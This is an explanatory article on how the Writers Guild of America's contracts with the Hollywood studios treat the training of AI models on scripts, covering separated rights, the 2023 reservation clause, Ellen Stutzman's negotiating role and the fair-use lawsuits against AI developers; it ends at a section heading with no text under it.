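# Ellen Stutzman on the use of writers' work to train AI models

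## Who owns a Hollywood script, and who bargains for its writer?

Ellen Stutzman is executive director of the Writers Guild of America West. In 2023 and 2026 she led the contract talks between American film and television writers and the Hollywood studios, which covered, among other subjects, the training of AI models on scripts. Writers are in an awkward position on that subject because most of them do not own the scripts they write.

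The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is two allied unions, West and East, that bargain jointly. They negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Every few years they renew the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), a collective contract of several hundred pages. It sets minimum terms for pay, credit, pensions and health cover, and a writer with enough bargaining power can negotiate better ones. The MBA's term for the scripts, stories and other writing it covers is "literary material".

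### The studio as author

Copyright in the United States normally belongs first to the person who wrote the work. But under section 201(b) of the Copyright Act, which Donahue quotes in *The Bounds of the Work for Hire Doctrine*, the employer counts as the author of a "work made for hire" and owns all the rights in it, unless the two sides have signed an agreement to the contrary. So when a studio hires someone to write a screenplay, the studio is legally the author. A writer who finishes a script alone and then sells it starts out with the copyright, but the sale ordinarily transfers it to the buyer.

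The screenwriter John August told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, that guild writers "do not hold copyright for the scripts we write" (August, 2023, *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*). He said the union had instead used its bargaining power over the decades to win contractual rights, including payment when a company reuses a writer's work. August sat on the guild's negotiating committee in 2023 and co-chaired it in 2026.

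The film "publication fee" is a small example of the guild getting studios to pay for a particular use of material they already own. A studio that wants to put a screenplay on a disc, or offer it online alongside the film, owns the text, so the guild had no copyright to enforce. Under the MBA, the studio still owes the credited writers a single payment of $12,500, shared between them, even if it never publishes the script.

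Much of a writer's pay and some of their rights, as well as their reputation, depend on credit. The guild has the final say on writing credits, and when writers dispute them, three independent arbiters read the drafts and decide.

### Separated rights: a pilot writer and a rewriter

Copyright is a bundle of rights, and the guild has negotiated for writers of original material to receive some of them in addition to payments. Writers Guild of America East's *Separated Rights*, a guide for members, explains who gets these "separated rights" and how. The binding conditions are in Article 16 of the MBA, where section A covers films and section B covers television. The full wording is in the Writers Guild of America's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020). It carries over into the later contracts wherever they do not amend it, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of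 the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023) and *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026).

Suppose a studio hires one writer to create the pilot of an original half-hour comedy and another to rewrite a film script the studio already owns.

The writer of a pilot has a good chance of qualifying for separated rights. Article 16.B.1 gives them to the writer of a format (a document laying out a proposed show's setting, premise and main characters), a story, or a story and teleplay, provided the program is not part of an established series. On a new series, the writer with the "Created by" credit gets the rights. If nobody wrote a format first, that is generally the person with the "Story by" or "Written by" credit on the pilot. A pilot adapted from a novel or a play generally has no separated rights.

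If the pilot writer qualifies, the studio has exclusive television rights in the material for 30 months from delivery, or four years if it is actively developing the show. To keep the right to make a series, the studio must secure a firm commitment for one within that window or, once the pilot has aired, within three years of the broadcast. If it does, it pays the pilot writer for every episode, no matter who writes the episode. In the last year of the 2020 contract, the minimum was $2,367 for a half-hour episode and 190 percent of that, about $4,500, for an hour-long one. If the studio misses its deadline, the series rights go back to the writer.

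Under Article 16.B.3, the writer keeps "all other rights", which the MBA calls the reserved rights. They include the right to turn the material into a stage play, a feature film, a book, a radio program, merchandise or an interactive program. The words "including, but not limited to" introduce that list, and Writers Guild of America East reads them broadly, as covering rights "now known or known in the future". AI training is not on the list, and whether the open-ended wording covers it is debatable.

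The reserved rights are limited. The pilot writer may not release a feature film based on the material until a year after the first broadcast or two years after delivery, whichever comes first. The studio can match any outside offer for several of the rights, and it can also buy them. The minimum price for the film rights is $20,000 or 2.5 percent of the film's direct budget, whichever is greater. For publication and merchandising rights, the minimum is 6 percent of the licensing receipts.

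There is also the "upset price", a fee well above the ordinary minimum. A studio that pays a pilot writer at least that much upfront may bargain freely for the reserved rights, but according to the guild's guide, it must negotiate, document and pay for them separately. Therefore, a better-paid pilot writer may well hold fewer rights than another with identical credits.

A writer who rewrites a film script is in a weaker position. Under Article 16.A, a film writer gets separated rights only by writing an original story with a complete and developed plot and characters, and receiving "Story by", "Written by" or "Screen Story by" credit. Someone who sharpens the dialogue and reorders the scenes might get "Screenplay by" credit or no credit, and would then have a fee and perhaps reuse payments, but no separated rights.

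A writer who rewrites a film can still get separated rights. The guild does not count earlier drafts written under its own contract as outside source material, so a later writer who changes the story enough to share the story credit also shares the rights. Television has stricter rules, which cover a great deal of ordinary work. Under Article 16.B.1, a writer hired to rewrite or polish someone else's teleplay gets no separated rights, and on an established series the company owns all the rights in the material, subject to some additional payments.

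Even a film writer who does qualify gets less than the pilot writer. The studio licenses publication and stage rights back to the film writer free of royalties, with time limits on their use. If the writer turns the script into a novel, the writer keeps the royalties but the studio gets the copyright in the novel. Article 16.A lists particular rights for the film writer, while under Article 16.B the television writer keeps every right not given to the company. This difference matters for AI training because the 2023 contract's reservation clause left the legality of training open and preserved the right of certain writers to object.

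### Ellen Stutzman

Stutzman came to the 2023 talks from the guild's staff. She began her career as a research analyst at a health care workers' union, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Ellen Stutzman ’04, Chief Negotiator of WGA, Leads Hollywood Writers*, and joined the WGA West in the same role in 2006. By 2018 she was assistant executive director, in charge of the agencies, contracts, legal affairs, and research and public policy departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ellen Stutzman* (2024). Writers take their questions about separated rights to the contracts department, so Article 16 was part of her job well before anyone proposed adding AI to the MBA. The guild's board also credited her with a "key strategic role" in its 2019 fight with the big talent agencies over packaging fees and other practices.

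The guild originally named David Young to lead the 2023 negotiation in *WGA Announces 2023 MBA Negotiating Committee*. Young had run the western union since 2005 and led it through the strike of 2007–08. On 28 February 2023, the guild told members that Young was on medical leave and that Stutzman would take over, the Los Angeles Times reported in *WGA chief negotiator David Young replaced due to illness* (2023). Talks were due to begin less than three weeks later, on 20 March.

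The contract expired on 1 May without a deal, and the writers went on strike the next day. The strike lasted 148 days. Stutzman later told The Cornell Daily Sun that she had kept the most essential proposals on the table throughout. The companies gave ground on smaller items, such as script fees for staff writers, hoping to end the strike, but the guild kept those gains and held out for the rest. An offer in August "just wasn't enough", Stutzman said. The two sides reached a deal on 24 September that included higher pay, minimum staffing for television writers' rooms, bonuses for successful streaming shows and the guild's first AI terms. Members ratified it on 9 October with 99 percent in favor.

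In November the board of the Writers Guild of America West promoted Stutzman to executive director, the top staff job. Chris Keyser, who had co-chaired the 2023 negotiating committee, told members in *Writers Guild of America West Executive Director Transition* that trusting her was perhaps the most important decision the committee made. Members approved her appointment in a September 2024 referendum by 2,279 votes to 72, or 97 percent of those who answered the question (Writers Guild of America West, 2024).

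In November 2025, the Writers Guild of America announced in *WGA Announces 2026 MBA Negotiating Committee* that she would return as chief negotiator for the next round. Those talks went much faster. The memorandum of the new terms is dated 4 April 2026. According to the dates in the Writers Guild of America West's *Press Room*, members ratified the contract on 24 April, a week before the old one expired. The new contract runs until 1 May 2030.

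### Three ways to train a model on scripts

To train a generative AI model on scripts, a developer copies them into a large collection of text and repeatedly has the model predict the next word or word fragment. After each round, software adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its predictions slightly better. The finished model can write new material in a similar style and can sometimes reproduce passages from the screenplays, but it does not store the screenplays as files.

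The technique is much the same whoever uses it. The writer's position is not.

If an AI company takes scripts without permission, the obvious party to object is the copyright owner, usually the studio. The guild cannot invoke the MBA against AI developers, because they never signed it. August told the Federal Trade Commission that Google, Facebook and OpenAI were doing most of the real work in AI and had no contract with the guild.

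An AI company might instead get a license from a studio. The copyright owner has then agreed to the copying, probably for a fee, so a complaint about unauthorized copying is much weaker. But the studio can license only the rights it has. If its library includes a pilot whose writer still holds the reserved rights, there is at least an argument about whether the studio could license that script for training. The studio is also a party to the MBA, so in this case the guild can bargain with it.

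The studio might also train a model itself, using scripts it owns. The writer would then have no outside copier to sue and no license fee to share in. A writer who objected could rely only on the MBA and any rights they had kept.

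## What did the 2023 contract decide about training AI on scripts?

The guild went into the 2023 talks asking for a ban on training AI on scripts covered by its contract. In a table of the negotiations as they stood on 1 May, the WGA (2023) listed three demands on AI: AI can't write or rewrite literary material, its output can't serve as source material, and "MBA-covered material can't be used to train AI". The guild recorded that the companies had rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about advances in technology instead.

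Later that month, August explained in *My history with AI* (2023) that the training demand was meant to stop companies from feeding writers' work "into the algorithm" to generate "new" versions of it.

The AMPTP publicly gave a different explanation for its refusal, saying that AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions for everybody" and needed "a lot more discussion", in a statement quoted in The Hollywood Reporter's *Writers Strike* (2023). As an example, it said writers wanted to use AI without changing how credits work, which it called complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted. According to Coyle (2023), in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles*, the studios thought it was too early to tackle AI at all and preferred to wait until 2026.

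The companies couldn't put off dealing with AI, because it became the most resonant issue of the strike. During the summer they offered terms on authorship. In a press release quoted in 404 Media's *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer*, they conceded that generative AI is not a person and so can't be a "writer" under the MBA.

The studios held out on training. Two days after the September deal, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation, that the studios would probably keep the right to train AI models on writers' work. According to Arunasalam's (2023) Reuters summary, *Hollywood studios can train AI models on writers' work under tentative deal*, executives didn't want to give up that right because they understood that technology companies were already training on film and television scripts. Their reluctance is understandable,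 because a studio that promised not to train on its own library would have restricted itself while AI developers, who had promised the guild nothing, continued training.

The final contract contains the reservation clause, which is paragraph F of a new Article 72 on generative AI. It neither includes the ban the guild had asked for nor gives the studios permission to train AI on scripts. The Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal* reproduces the signature block, which shows that Stutzman signed the agreement for both unions as chief negotiator.

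### The reservation clause, phrase by phrase

In Paragraph F of the memorandum of agreement published by the WGA (2023), the parties acknowledge that the law on generative AI is unsettled, and each reserves its rights except where Article 72 expressly deals with the matter. For example, nothing in the article restricts certain television writers, or the guild on their behalf, from asserting that AI training falls within the rights they kept and that the law doesn't otherwise permit it.

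Describing the law as "uncertain and rapidly developing" meant that neither side conceded anything about copyright. The description was fair in September 2023. Coyle noted that seventeen authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, had sued OpenAI over their books just the week before.

The phrase "each party is reserving all rights" applies to the companies too, so the studios kept whatever right a copyright owner has to run its own scripts through its own software.

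The exception for matters "expressly addressed" in Article 72 makes little difference to training. The article has firm rules on authorship, pay and disclosure, and a studio can't use its reserved rights to avoid them, but the article mentions training only in paragraph F.

The example covers "any writer who has retained reserved rights under Article 16.B", meaning television writers who qualified for separated rights and haven't since sold the reserved part. The guild can make the argument for them, which could matter a good deal to a writer reluctant to challenge a past and possibly future employer alone. The negotiators thought these writers' claim was worth spelling out, but because the sentence begins with "For example", it doesn't cancel the general reservation for everyone else.

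The phrase "train, inform, or in any other way develop" covers a broad range of uses. It might include giving a finished model old scripts as reference material, as well as training a model from scratch. The wording also doesn't distinguish between a studio's own system and an outside developer's.

Writers keep the freedom to assert both that training is within the reserved rights and that it "is not otherwise permitted under applicable law". A writer might persuade an arbitrator on the first point and still face the argument that fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, allowed the training. It is arguable whether fair use is a defense to a claim under a union contract, and the clause doesn't settle the question.

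The words "nothing in this Article 72" also limit the clause to that article, so a studio could still cite another part of the MBA, or the writer's individual contract, as the source of a right to train.

The guild's summary for members is broader. In it, the Writers Guild of America reserves the right to assert that using "writers' material" to train AI is "prohibited by MBA or other law". The summary omits the companies' reservation and any mention of Article 16.B, so a reader could easily take the example to cover every writer. It is defensible as a description of the guild's half of the opening sentence, since the guild did reserve all its rights. But the summary includes a notice that the memorandum controls if the two differ, so anyone making a claim would have to rely on the memorandum, which is narrower and more even-handed.

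### What a reservation does

A reservation of rights is a precaution against waiver, which is the loss of a right by giving it up or appearing to. Without paragraph F, the studios could easily have argued that the guild had accepted their right to train, because it demanded a ban on training, dropped the demand, and then signed a detailed article on AI with no rule against training. Paragraph F makes that argument much harder. It also makes it harder for the guild to claim that the studios gave up a right to train by agreeing to the article.

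The clause doesn't ban training, set a price for it, or require a studio to ask the writer first. It doesn't decide what copyright law allows, and it gives writers no claim against training that they didn't have before the contract took effect.

### What the pilot writer and the rewriter could argue

Suppose a studio trains a model on both the comedy pilot and the rewritten film script from the earlier examples.

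The pilot writer fits the example if they still hold the reserved rights. They would start from the words "all other rights" in Article 16.B.3 and argue that the company never bought a right to train, so the writer kept it. If that argument succeeded, the company would presumably have to buy the right. The MBA sets minimum prices for film and merchandising rights but not for this one.

The studio could reasonably reply that the listed rights, such as stage plays, books and merchandise, are mostly ways of presenting the story to the public. Training uses the script as data, and the public might never see a word of it. The studio could add that it owns the copyright, and that building a tool to develop television shows is part of the television business it paid for. Neither side has an obviously winning argument.

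Even if the pilot writer won, the claim would cover only that writer's own literary material. If the comedy ran for 60 episodes, other people probably wrote most of them and had no reserved rights in their scripts, so the studio could still train on most of those scripts. The example wouldn't apply to a pilot writer who had sold the reserved rights.

Article 2 generally limits the 2023 contract's terms on rights in material to work commissioned on or after 25 September 2023. Much of what a studio would want to train on is older. The writer of a 2012 pilot, for example, would have to rely on the separated rights in the contract in force at the time. Paragraph F neither removes nor improves those rights.

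A writer who rewrites someone else's film script is much worse off. The example doesn't cover this writer, who has no separated rights, and a rewrite done as work made for hire leaves the writer no copyright to sue on. Fasken's *The WGA Strike* (2023), a law firm's analysis, says writers employed on those terms "may still find their words being used to train AI systems".

The rewriter is left with the general reservation, under which the guild could argue that another part of the MBA restricts training, or that training is a reuse the company must pay for. The guild would first have to find a provision that supports either argument, and paragraph F doesn't contain one. Rewriters could instead ask for a no-training clause in their own contracts, but most probably lack the bargaining power to get one.

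A film writer with separated rights is in between. Those rights come from Article 16.A, which the example in paragraph F doesn't mention, and the "all other rights" argument can't be made under that article.

### Barred, allowed or undecided?

Commentators came away from the contract with three incompatible accounts of it.

Nothing in Article 72 of the 2023 contract forbids training AI on guild members' work, though some thought the guild had won a ban. Susan Abramovitch, an entertainment lawyer at Gowling WLG, wrote that the guild had succeeded in preventing studios from training generative AI on its materials without its permission. She quoted the guild's summary as evidence, but the sentence she quoted only reserves a right to assert that training is prohibited. She also suggested that courts might permit training while the contract forbade it for guild members' work.

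Oliver Mayer, who heads dramatic writing at the University of Southern California's School of Dramatic Arts, said in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry* that companies had realized "they cannot have writers train AI". If Mayer meant that studios can't train AI on scripts, the contract doesn't support that. Its nearest rule is that a company can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write.

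Others thought the studios had won. *Hollywood Screenwriters and Studios Strike a Bargain on AI*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, listed among the deal's terms that studios "can train machine learning models on a writer's work", but the deal has no such term. The Journal's report that studios would "retain" the right was closer, because the companies did keep whatever rights they already had. But "retain" implies that they already had a right to train on every script, including a pilot whose writer still holds the reserved rights.

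Coyle wrote that the contract does not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they own and that the guild had left the question to the legal system.

Adam Conover, a member of the guild's negotiating committee, said in The Ankler's *‘We Didn’t Anticipate the Groundswell of Support’* that the outcome had been "inaccurately reported in some places as studios have the right to train". He said both sides had reserved their rights, and he called training "a site of future battle". The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* also says that both parties reserved their rights.

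Conover's reading, that the contract didn't decide whether studios may train AI on scripts, fits the text best. In practice, leaving the question open favors the studios. They have the scripts and usually the copyright, so they can start training unless somebody stops them, while a writer has to find out about it, bring a claim and win. Coyle reported that the media executive Barry Diller complained that the guild had "ended up with a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". His complaint is unfair to the contract's AI article as a whole but close to right about training.

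Studios have some reasons for caution outside the contract. Producers usually promise distributors and broadcasters that a script is original and doesn't infringe anyone's rights, and their insurance relies on similar statements. Abramovitch warned that using copyrighted works to train a scriptwriting model could put both the promises and the insurance at risk while the law was unsettled. The risk is presumably lower for a studio that uses only scripts it fully owns.

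### The other AI terms and the twice-yearly meetings

The rest of Article 72 is mostly about what AI produces, and there the guild got much more of what it wanted. Under the contract, AI is not a writer, and its output is not literary material. A company that gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from must disclose where it came from, and can't use it to reduce the writer's pay, credit or separated rights. A writer given an AI-generated screenplay therefore gets at least the minimum for a full screenplay rather than the lower rewrite fee. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to.

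Paragraph G developed from the companies' original offer of annual meetings. If the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the company's "use and intended use" of generative AI in developing and producing films and shows. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements. The guild also keeps its separate right under federal labor law to seek information it needs to enforce the article.

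The guild held these meetings with each major studio individually and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with it, according to Written By, the guild's magazine. That is mildly reassuring about AI-written scripts, but it is no evidence about training, which the magazine's account doesn't mention. The guild may have learned things it can't repeat, or the subject may have barely come up. Paragraph G would seem to cover a studio's plan to train its own scriptwriting tool. It less clearly covers a license to an outside AI developer, and the 2026 contract added a notice clause for some of these licenses.

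No grievance, arbitration or lawsuit is known to rely on paragraph F. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page for members updated on 13 November 2026, mentions none. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the page lists only some of the guild's policy work and labor arbitrations often stay private. The later memorandum from the Writers Guild of America shows that the guild and the companies amended paragraph G in the 2026 talks but did not change paragraph F, so the reservation carries over into the new contract.

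## What do Stutzman and the guild say about AI companies and copyright?

In the first days of the 2023 strike, Stutzman told Reuters that some guild members called AI "plagiarism machines". In *'Plagiarism machines'*, Chmielewski and Richwine (2023) also quote her own, milder view that the guild had made "a reasonable proposal" for companies to keep AI out of film and television writing and not try to replace writers.

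Stutzman's opponents in May were the studios. In the same article, August described what the negotiators called the "Nora Ephron problem", after the writer of *When Harry Met Sally*. A studio could train a model on all of Ephron's scripts and have it write a comedy in her voice. August said the guild's proposals would prevent that.

By late September the guild had given up its demand for a ban on training, and Stutzman was talking about AI companies as an opponent. On 27 September, the day writers could go back to work, the NPR host Ailsa Chang asked whether the new contract protected screenwriters from what had led authors to sue OpenAI, the use of their books to train ChatGPT.

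Stutzman replied that in this business "the companies own the copyright", so the guild was "aligned with the companies, essentially", according to the transcript in WYSO's *Chief WGA negotiator weighs in on tentative union deal*. The guild agreed with the authors that ChatGPT "did not have the right" to take their books or guild members' scripts and profit from them, and it would pursue this "on a policy basis". She didn't point to any protection in the contract or mention the reservation clause in the interview. The clause would have been a poor answer to Chang's question because OpenAI never signed the MBA.

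She left some steps of her argument unstated. Copying a script without permission wrongs the copyright owner, which for most guild scripts is a studio. The studio and the writer both stand to lose if an AI company takes the script for free, so the guild can support the studio's complaint. But the guild can't sue as the owner, so it has to persuade legislators, judges or the studios to act, which is presumably what she meant by "policy".

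None of this helps a writer against a studio that trains a model on its own scripts or licenses them to an AI company, because the studio owns the scripts and has consented to their use. Stutzman was talking only about ChatGPT, so this isn't a flaw in what she said. But her argument doesn't address the Nora Ephron problem, and the alliance she described lasts only as long as the studios want to keep AI companies out.

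She also simplified, since some television writers keep reserved rights in material whose copyright belongs to a studio. The guild's leaders later based a legal argument on those rights.

### The December 2024 letter

On 11 December 2024, the board of directors of the WGA West and the council of the WGA East wrote to the chief executives of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios. They told the studios to take "immediate legal action" against any company that had trained AI on guild members' work. TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* includes the full letter. Stutzman was executive director of the WGA West by then, but the claims in the letter are those of the board and council, not hers.

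The letter followed an article in The Atlantic, which the WGA cited, about a collection of subtitles that AI companies used as training data. The reporter, Alex Reisner, reported that the collection contained dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, and that its users included Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg. The collection covered every Best Picture winner from 1950 to 2016 and episodes of *The Sopranos*, *The Simpsons* and *Seinfeld*.

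Advanced Television's *WGA tells studios to sue AI trainers* (2024) notes that the text came from OpenSubtitles.org, not from scripts. Subtitles omit the scene descriptions and action but include the dialogue, which is most of what a sitcom's writers write.

The boards turned Stutzman's argument into a reproach, saying that the studios own the copyrights and "have done nothing to stop this theft". They also made a new argument, that Article 50 of the MBA provides that studios hold "in trust" the rights reserved to certain writers. For television writers with separated rights, the boards said, these include the right to use the material to train AI. A studio holding that right in trust would have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in the writer's interest, to protect it against unauthorized training.

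This goes well beyond the 2023 contract. The reservation clause preserved the guild's freedom to assert that training falls within the reserved rights, and here the boards asserted it as a fact. If they are wrong, the studio has no training right to protect. Even if they are right, the studio may not have to sue, because a trustee usually has some discretion over how to protect what it holds. A studio could argue that suing Apple or Meta while the law was unsettled would be expensive and might produce a bad precedent.

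The trust argument also helps only writers who still hold reserved rights. The pilot writer might hold some, but the rewriter would have to rely on the studio suing for its own reasons.

### How the studios responded

All seven studios either declined to comment or didn't respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI*. Lionsgate, a smaller studio, had already announced in September 2024 that the start-up Runway would build it an AI model to help with work such as storyboarding.

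Veena Sud, the creator of *The Killing*, was among the writers whose work appeared in the subtitle data. She told the Los Angeles Times that developers would keep taking writers' words "until a court finds it illegal, until the studios take action" (*Hollywood writers say AI is ripping off their work*, 2025).

Some studios did go to court later that year. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit in September. In December, Disney sent Google a letter demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights, around the time it agreed to license characters to OpenAI.

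The guild had asked for lawsuits, and the studios did sue Midjourney, but those suits were not quite what it wanted. They are mainly about pictures of famous characters, such as Darth Vader and Superman, not dialogue, and Midjourney isn't one of the companies The Atlantic reportedly named. The studios also had good reasons of their own to sue, since those characters earn money from toys and theme parks as well as films, so the guild's letter may have had little to do with the suits.

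### Bills and briefs

The guild did the policy work that Stutzman had promised. In October 2023, weeks after her NPR interview, its two branches filed a joint comment in the US Copyright Office's inquiry into AI. Hundreds of members sent their own comments through a form the guild provided.

Much of the guild's lobbying has been for disclosure. A copyright owner can't easily sue over training, or charge for it, without knowing which works a developer used, and the subtitle collection became publicly known because a journalist investigated. According to a WGA West list, the guild endorsed a federal bill in April 2024 that would make developers disclose all the copyrighted works in their training data. It also supported a California bill from February 2025 that would require developers to give copyright owners information about the use of their material.

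Under the California bill, the studio would get the information about a typical script. The TRAIN Act, a federal bill that the WGA East endorsed, would do more for writers. Rights holders who believed in good faith that a developer had copied their work could subpoena its training records. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had made copies unless it proved otherwise. By the guild's account, the bill covers people with separated rights, so the pilot writer, but not the rewriter, could demand the records without waiting for the studio.

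The guild's West branch has also lobbied the European Union, responding to consultations on general-purpose AI in September 2024 and on copyright and generative AI in November 2026.

In court, the guild can take part only by filing an amicus brief, a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case. Both branches joined one in November 2025 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, supporting a ruling that AI training on copyrighted material without consent had not been fair use. In October 2026 they joined two more briefs in the litigation by The New York Times and others against Microsoft and OpenAI.

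The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians also signed one of those briefs, in which the unions try to bring workers into what is otherwise a dispute between companies. Phillips (2026) reports in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* that the unions argue unlicensed training hurts the many people who make the work as well as the companies that publish it.

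### Is training fair use?

The guild calls unlicensed training theft. AI developers reply that it is fair use, which doesn't require permission. *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) lists the four factors a court weighs in deciding fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the purpose factor, it helps a defendant if the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

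Developers have a serious argument that they don't need a license to train models on writers' work. Software analyzes the copies in a training set, and nobody reads them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says the works "are not copied to be consumed or distributed", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A person may study a hundred screenplays to learn how comedy works without owing anyone a license, and developers think training a model is similar enough.

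The obvious objection is that a person who studies screenplays can't then write thousands of them a day. Judges' disagreement has been roughly about how much weight this objection deserves.

The Ross ruling, which the guild supported, is the most favorable to copyright owners, but it concerns a very different kind of AI. Ross was a start-up building a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's research service, Westlaw.

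In February 2025 a Delaware trial court held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them wasn't fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the ruling as the first US decision on how fair use applies to AI training data. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's and meant to compete with Westlaw directly, and some law firms had already switched.

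The opinion notes that Ross's AI was not generative. It only found existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the opinion's reasoning in the generative AI cases. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes the rights holders' case for extending that reasoning to generative AI, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

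The reasoning about competition is the part useful to screenwriters. A program built to write sitcom scripts competes with sitcom scripts much as Ross competed with Westlaw. A general chatbot that can also write a sitcom is a harder case because people use it for so many other things.

The ruling may not stand, because in November Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. Ross argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. No decision on the request was known by early December 2026.

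In June 2025, two California judges ruled two days apart that training generative AI was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the books used to train the Claude models. Judge William Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" and held that it was fair use, as was Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and he did not accept that as fair use. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion that September.

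If other judges follow Alsup, a lot will depend on where a developer got its copies. That could matter for the subtitle collection, since the studios apparently never agreed to it. But a developer that bought the same films on disc would be in a much better legal position. The guild objects to the training itself, however the developer got the text.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria was far more sympathetic to the guild's kind of complaint, but Meta still won on fair use. He thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful in most cases, because the resulting product could flood the market with similar works and weaken people's incentive to create. He ruled against the authors who sued because they had not put together the evidence to prove this, a failure Contreras blames on "poor lawyering".

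Chhabria's theory, which lawyers call market dilution, fits the Nora Ephron problem better than anything else in these rulings. Copyright doesn't protect a writer's voice, so a new comedy in Ephron's manner that copied none of her lines or plots probably wouldn't infringe. An objection to it has to be about the copying done to train the model, and market dilution would let a court consider the imitation comedies when it judges that copying. But this is one trial judge's theory, and Alsup saw the matter differently.

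### The New York Times case

The next big ruling should come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein is overseeing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. They include the Authors Guild's suit of September 2023, almost certainly the one Chang had asked Stutzman about. The Third Circuit's decision and the two from California don't bind Stein.

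In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied their articles without a license to build products that compete with them. OpenAI replies that the training was transformative and that ChatGPT rarely repeats an article. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If that figure is right, fewer than one chat in 800,000 produced a verbatim output, which is good evidence that ChatGPT doesn't work as a free copy of the newspaper. It is much weaker evidence about market dilution, which doesn't depend on verbatim copying.

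The US Justice Department also backed OpenAI, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party. It thinks the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't.

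On 6 November Stein accepted 56 outside briefs. The list of filers supports Stutzman's remark about being aligned with the companies, because the guild is on the same side as the Copyright Alliance, a trade group that represents Disney, Paramount and others. Midjourney, which the studios are suing, and Runway, Lionsgate's partner, back OpenAI. No ruling was known by early December.

### What a writer without copyright would gain

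If the publishers win and later courts apply the same reasoning to film and television, a studio could sue a developer that had trained on the comedy pilot and the rewritten film script, or charge it for a license. Either way, the money would go to the studio. Under the Copyright Act, only the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right can sue for infringement, and someone who writes a script as work made for hire is ordinarily neither. The pilot writer might have a better case by arguing that the studio holds some of the rights in trust.

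Novelists are in a better position than screenwriters because they often keep their copyrights. The Anthropic settlement paid the owners of rights in books, including many of the writers. A similar settlement over scripts would mostly pay studios.

The unions' brief has the same problem. The market factor in fair use concerns the value of the copyrighted work, not the writer's wages. If AI scripts reduce the demand for new writers but don't lower the value of a studio's old library, the writers suffer a real loss that may not count under copyright law.

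Writers could still benefit indirectly. If developers need permission to use scripts, the studios can sell it, and the guild can bargain for a share of the price, as it did when it won payments for reruns. Some studios might refuse to sell, which would keep their scripts out of outside developers' models. But the studios would decide, and they could license scripts over their writers' objections if they liked the price.

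If OpenAI wins, the guild's demand that studios sue would be much weaker, at least where the developer obtained its copies lawfully. The studios would have little to charge AI companies for, so there would be little revenue for the guild to share in.

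## What happens when a studio licenses scripts for AI training?

A studio that objects to an AI company taking its scripts without paying may still be willing to license them for a fee. Stutzman said the guild was aligned with the studios, but that holds only until a studio makes such a deal. The deal earns the studio money and may give the writers a new competitor trained on their own work.

A writer might accept a share of the fee, or might not want anyone to train AI on the script at any price. The guild demanded a ban in 2023, but by 2026 it was asking for payment.

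### Disney and OpenAI

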